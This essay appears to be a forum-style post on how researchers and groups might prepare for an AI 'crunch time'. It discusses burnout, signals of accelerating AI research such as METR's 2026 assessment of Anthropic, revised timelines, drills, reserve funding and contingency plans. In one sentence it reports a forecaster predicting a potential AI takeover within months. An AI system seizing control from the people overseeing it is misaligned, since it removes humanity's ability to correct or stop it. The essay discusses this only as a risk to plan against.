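A person can be calm and still respond badly to an emergency. Anna Salamon (2022), in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, argued that the right response depends on how much time there is and how well people know what to do. Someone with five hours to deal with a problem may be right to skip sleep, but someone with a year should probably sleep as usual. In her view, people who don't understand the problem well should mostly avoid giving up health, friendships and wide interests for extra hours of work, even when time is short, because these are more likely to help than the particular task people would sacrifice them for.

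Salamon thought the maps for AI risk were poor, so she wanted people to build abilities that would be useful in many situations, including honesty under pressure, scientific and engineering skill, and experience finishing projects with others. Her advice depended less on timing, and she did not know whether the most dangerous period was two years away or more than thirty. She had seen people burn themselves out on fairly arbitrary machine learning internships because AI risk seemed to require it, and some told her they could no longer keep up serious hobbies.

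This limits how far anyone should take Tyre's idea of unrestrained effort. A researcher can spend their savings on a week of computing without harming their health, but months of overwork may harm it. Salamon's argument allows more sacrifice once people know exactly what needs doing. For example, a team that has found a dangerous fault in a model due for release on Friday has a clear task and a short deadline, so it can sensibly work late until then.

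### Unfamiliar problems and other people

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, advised people to practise on many different problems. This fits Salamon's point about poor maps. If nobody knows which problem will matter most in the final stretch, a researcher who has worked on only one kind may have learned methods that suit nothing else. Repeatedly starting on unfamiliar problems at least gives practice in finding out what a problem is, which is also what Tyre meant by looking at things afresh.

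Some evidence suggests that the benefits of such training may be limited. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of chess, music and working-memory training, and found that the training did little or nothing for unrelated abilities after accounting for placebo effects. Wentworth's advice is more promising than chess lessons because the practice resembles the eventual work. To keep the resemblance close, a researcher could choose real technical questions in unfamiliar fields, set a deadline, and have an expert judge the result.

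Communication is easier to justify, because people will need it whatever the problem turns out to be. Ammann's experience with COVID-19 suggests that groups lose a lot of time when members can't explain what they have found or what they need. Working with AI agents also requires it. OpenAI found that people stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and anyone who does so has to understand what has gone wrong and say clearly what to do instead. Communication is also one of the few skills here with quick feedback. A researcher can write up a plan, ask a colleague to carry it out without help, and see the same day which parts were unclear.

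## How would groups know that the period had begun, and what should they have ready?

Even well-trained people can lose weeks arguing about whether to drop their ordinary work. In a comment on Tyre's post, Chris Leong asked who would declare crunch time, what evidence would justify it, and whether there should be several levels of alert. Leong expected that if nobody discussed this beforehand, people would spend far too much of the available time arguing about it.

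### One peak, several or none

In a later analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, crunch time is a period when many important decisions about how transformative AI turns out fall close together. These decisions differ in how much they matter and how easy they are to influence. An engineer may be able to stop a risky release, for example, but have no say over a law. Nobody knows whether there will be one such period or several, and there may be none if the most important decisions are already past or if people lose their influence gradually. Government officials and laboratory staff could also face their most important decisions in different years.

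The concept is still useful as a signal to change how one works. Before the period begins, people may do best to study or look for a more influential job, so that they can do more later. Once it begins, they should mostly act with the skills and position they have. The term "crunch time" can also sum up a lot of evidence and help many people coordinate. But they need to agree on how long a period they mean, because one day of crunch time calls for different behaviour from five years of it.

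Groups may never be sure that the period has begun. A group's estimate of the probability might jump from 5% to 65%, or it might stay near 48% throughout, in which case a group that waits until it is more than half sure will never act. Leong's levels of alert would help because a group could take easy steps at a low probability and save more demanding ones for a higher probability.

In January, Colbourn (2026) put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that year at 10%. He argued in *AI Risk timelines* that this was enough to act on, and wrote that it was "way past crunch time already". The reply *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%* disputed the figure. A 10% chance of catastrophe can justify a treaty, but it is a poor reason for one person to live as if in an emergency. If the chance stayed at 10% a year, there would still be a 35% chance of no AGI after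 ten years.

### What would count as evidence

Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she would like AI companies to publish the share of their pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) that AI mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. A rising share would show how capable the systems are and how much the company defers to them. She would also track how much management and approval companies hand over to AI.

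The amount of code a company produces is a weaker sign, as readers pointed out in a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR. Suppose a researcher spends half their time on code and half on other work, and each result needs a fixed amount of both. If AI makes coding instant, the researcher can spend all their time on the other work, which at most doubles their results however much code the AI writes.

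Cotra thought the clearest sign would be a company noticing that it was making discoveries faster than before. She called this very late evidence, but said a company that saw it should definitely sound the alarm.

She doubted that benchmarks alone would lead anyone to do so. Models reach the top of one set of tests, researchers build a harder set, and nobody knows which score would mean danger. In January 2026, for example, she predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR's estimate for a new Anthropic model was already about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous one. The test had so few tasks of that length that the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5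 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they now preferred to forecast from how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because nobody could say what task length would mean AI could automate the job.

Asking staff how much faster they work also has problems. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's employee survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

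Cotra wanted companies to report their best internal scores every three months, even when they had nothing to release, because a company could use a powerful model for its own research long before selling it. She preferred that they publish the scores rather than report them confidentially to a government agency, which might lack the staff to interpret them. She pictured the alarm as a society-wide conversation, like the one about COVID-19, in which known sceptics could look at the data and change their minds. Rumours at San Francisco parties would not persuade governments to do anything costly. Companies have reasons to resist publishing, since their scores can attract imitators if they look too good or worry investors if they look too poor.

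### The evidence in late 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published the closest thing yet to the evidence Cotra wanted. A small team had spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team studied internal results for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. This estimate depends a good deal on the method, as the table shows.

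| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's central estimate | about 2 times |
| METR's overall range | about 1.3 to 3 times |
| Range across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Result when the analysis includes other companies' models | 1.4 times |

The earlier rate covers March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it is less certain how much faster Anthropic is getting at messier work.

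The public also cannot properly check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The redactions and ambiguity make it harder for sceptics to change their minds in the way Cotra hoped.

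An earlier disclosure shows why outside access matters. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

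The factor of two matters because it appears in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI R&D automation is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

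Leong's question about who decides therefore has a partial answer. One company made a declaration about itself, using a definition it had written in advance. Having the definition ready prevented some argument, but a researcher elsewhere cannot tell from it whether to change jobs.

### The dispute over whether it has begun

Several forecasters changed their minds within days. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. It had also given less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much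 as they now believed it was. Several methods gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but many of them depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The forecasters also published quickly and warned that there might be errors.

On 13 November, Nikola Jurkovic, who had worked on METR's October review of Anthropic, wrote that the median date for superintelligence might be early 2028 if nobody slowed development. Superintelligence means AI better than people at nearly everything. That month Paul Christiano, whose earlier views had inspired Tyre's essay, predicted a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

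Mowshowitz himself was more cautious on 18 November, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He said he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to such a researcher had appeared by the end of 2028.

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 30 November 2026) makes a more basic objection. It argues that AI progress looks exponential only because investment keeps rising, and that progress would slow if investment did. METR's finding about training compute is evidence that rising investment doesn't fully explain Anthropic's acceleration, though a company can also spend more on staff and experiments. The objection is stronger as a warning about forecasts that assume spending will keep growing.

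In March 2025, the LessWrong writer Thane Ruthenis argued that training on tasks with easily checked answers would not produce the general ability that open-ended research needs. METR's evidence cannot settle this because it comes mainly from such tasks. But OpenAI's agents have become more successful at research tasks, which makes Ruthenis's position less plausible.

Past forecasts can help a group judge how far to discount new ones. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Most forecasters had expected too little progress, and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical events, were among the furthest off. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. If the same ratio held, developments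 forecast within a year would take one to three years. That whole range falls within what Tyre called final crunch time, so a group has good reason to finish its short preparations now.

### Drills and tabletop exercises

In the comments on Tyre's post, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested fire drills and snap drills, in which people act for a set time as if a given AI event had happened. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, had never run one when he wrote the comment. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, called for safety drills at least once a year, but there are few public accounts of the results of such drills.

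Tabletop exercises have become more common. Players act as governments and companies and respond to events as a facilitator announces them. Kokotajlo later used about 25 of these exercises to prepare a detailed scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The facilitators of another exercise, Intelligence Rising, reported in 2024 on 43 games played over four years. Their impression was that races between players were destabilising, and that players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them hold. These impressions are not evidence that anyone made better decisions afterwards.

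Two US government exercises had a more tangible result. In June 2024, the cybersecurity agency CISA gathered more than 50 specialists from government and industry to spend four hours responding to an imagined security incident involving AI. After a second exercise, it published a guide in January 2025 on how companies and agencies should share information about such incidents.

Because people do their real jobs in a drill, it can find faults that a role-playing game misses. A research group could take an afternoon to act as if a laboratory had just reported a fivefold acceleration. It might discover that only one person can approve spending, or that nobody knows which projects to stop. The drill needn't involve the intense pressure that Nora Ammann warned about.

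### People, money and access

A group that already works well together saves time in an emergency, as Ammann saw during COVID-19. In 2022, Gavin Leech and Jan Kulveit proposed an emergency response team with reservists who would keep their ordinary jobs until called. Sentinel, which the forecaster Nuño Sempere helped found in 2024, took up a similar idea. Its forecasters look for early signs of global catastrophes and publish weekly briefs. This gives them regular practice together, whereas people on a reserve list may be busy when called or may never have worked with one another.

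Money held in reserve is useful only if someone can release it quickly. A funder that takes three months to approve a grant uses up half a six-month window. Fast Grants, which the economist Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison helped start for COVID-19 research in 2020, aimed to decide within 48 hours. In a later survey, 64% of the recipients who replied said the work would not have happened without the grant. Recipients have a reason to overstate the grant's importance, but the programme shows that a funder can cut the wait from months to days if it settles beforehand who decides and how much they may spend.

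Outsiders also may not be able to buy the AI they want. Cotra described a company so far ahead that it sells products only slightly better than its rivals' and keeps its best models for itself. Even a safety group with a large budget might then have to use older systems. Researchers inside the company would have access but might not be free to publish what they learned.

METR's work at Anthropic is a compromise between the two positions. The team saw private data without joining the company, and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything important. It did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Negotiating such terms takes time, so groups that want similar access should start now.

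### Plans written in advance

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has written plans that depend on what others do. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) would first pause AI research and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Anthropic's Dario Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A written plan lets the two sides find this disagreement before they have to act, even if it does not resolve it.

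Writing a plan down also lets other people test it. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new model before using it for their own AI research, and committed Anthropic to 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this proposal in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and the 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were short because companies could keep using their previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might add a year or two. The result depends on an uncertain forecasting model, but it gives him a reason to look for stronger measures while there is still time.

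### From three years to one

Jurkovic has written advice for two deadlines. In December 2024 he published *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, in which he defined AGI as AI able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022 and said he expected it around the end of 2027. He advised people to join the few organisations that would have influence, make themselves known to decision-makers, and plan year by year. He suggested that anyone doing one thing in order to do another later should consider trying the second immediately. He also told readers to protect their health, since they would need to be in good shape well into the period.

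Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, favours work that could produce results within 6 to 12 months, much of it aimed at slowing or pausing AI development. He thinks most non-technical people in AI safety are working on things that will take too long. He recommends that people without technical skills try to persuade the laboratories directly or lobby California's government. He would turn to the federal government if there were an incident about ten times as severe as an earlier one involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

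His technical advice has changed too. In 2024 he expected outside researchers to become largely irrelevant once AI did most of the research. He now wants outsiders to measure AI progress and how companies use their computing power, so that it would be possible to verify a pause. He also wants them to investigate incidents from inside the companies. METR's report, which changed many forecasts, is a good argument for this. He still wants some people to work on alignment, especially of the first automated researchers, in case superintelligence comes soon.

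Long training is hard to justify on the shorter deadline. By the break-even formula for learning a tool, a full-time year of study would have to double someone's output to make up for the lost work within two years of starting, and few courses do that. A researcher who can already help with an assessment or a safety test should probably do so now and learn whatever the work requires.

But the deadline may move again. In February 2026 Jurkovic moved his median for AGI later, to the end of 2029, because AI had affected the world less than he expected. In November he moved it back to about the end of 2027. Even if his current median is right, there is about a 50% chance that AGI will arrive later. In the 2025 discussion *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued that people trying to reduce existential risk already put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI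 arrives within ten years. Mowshowitz wants every plan for 2027 to have a fallback in case the crucial events come later.

If a campaign to slow AI succeeded, long training would become more valuable because people would have years to use what they learned. The field therefore still needs some people to study difficult subjects such as alignment theory. Students and others with little influence over the next year are best placed to do this, because they give up the least by staying out of the immediate effort.
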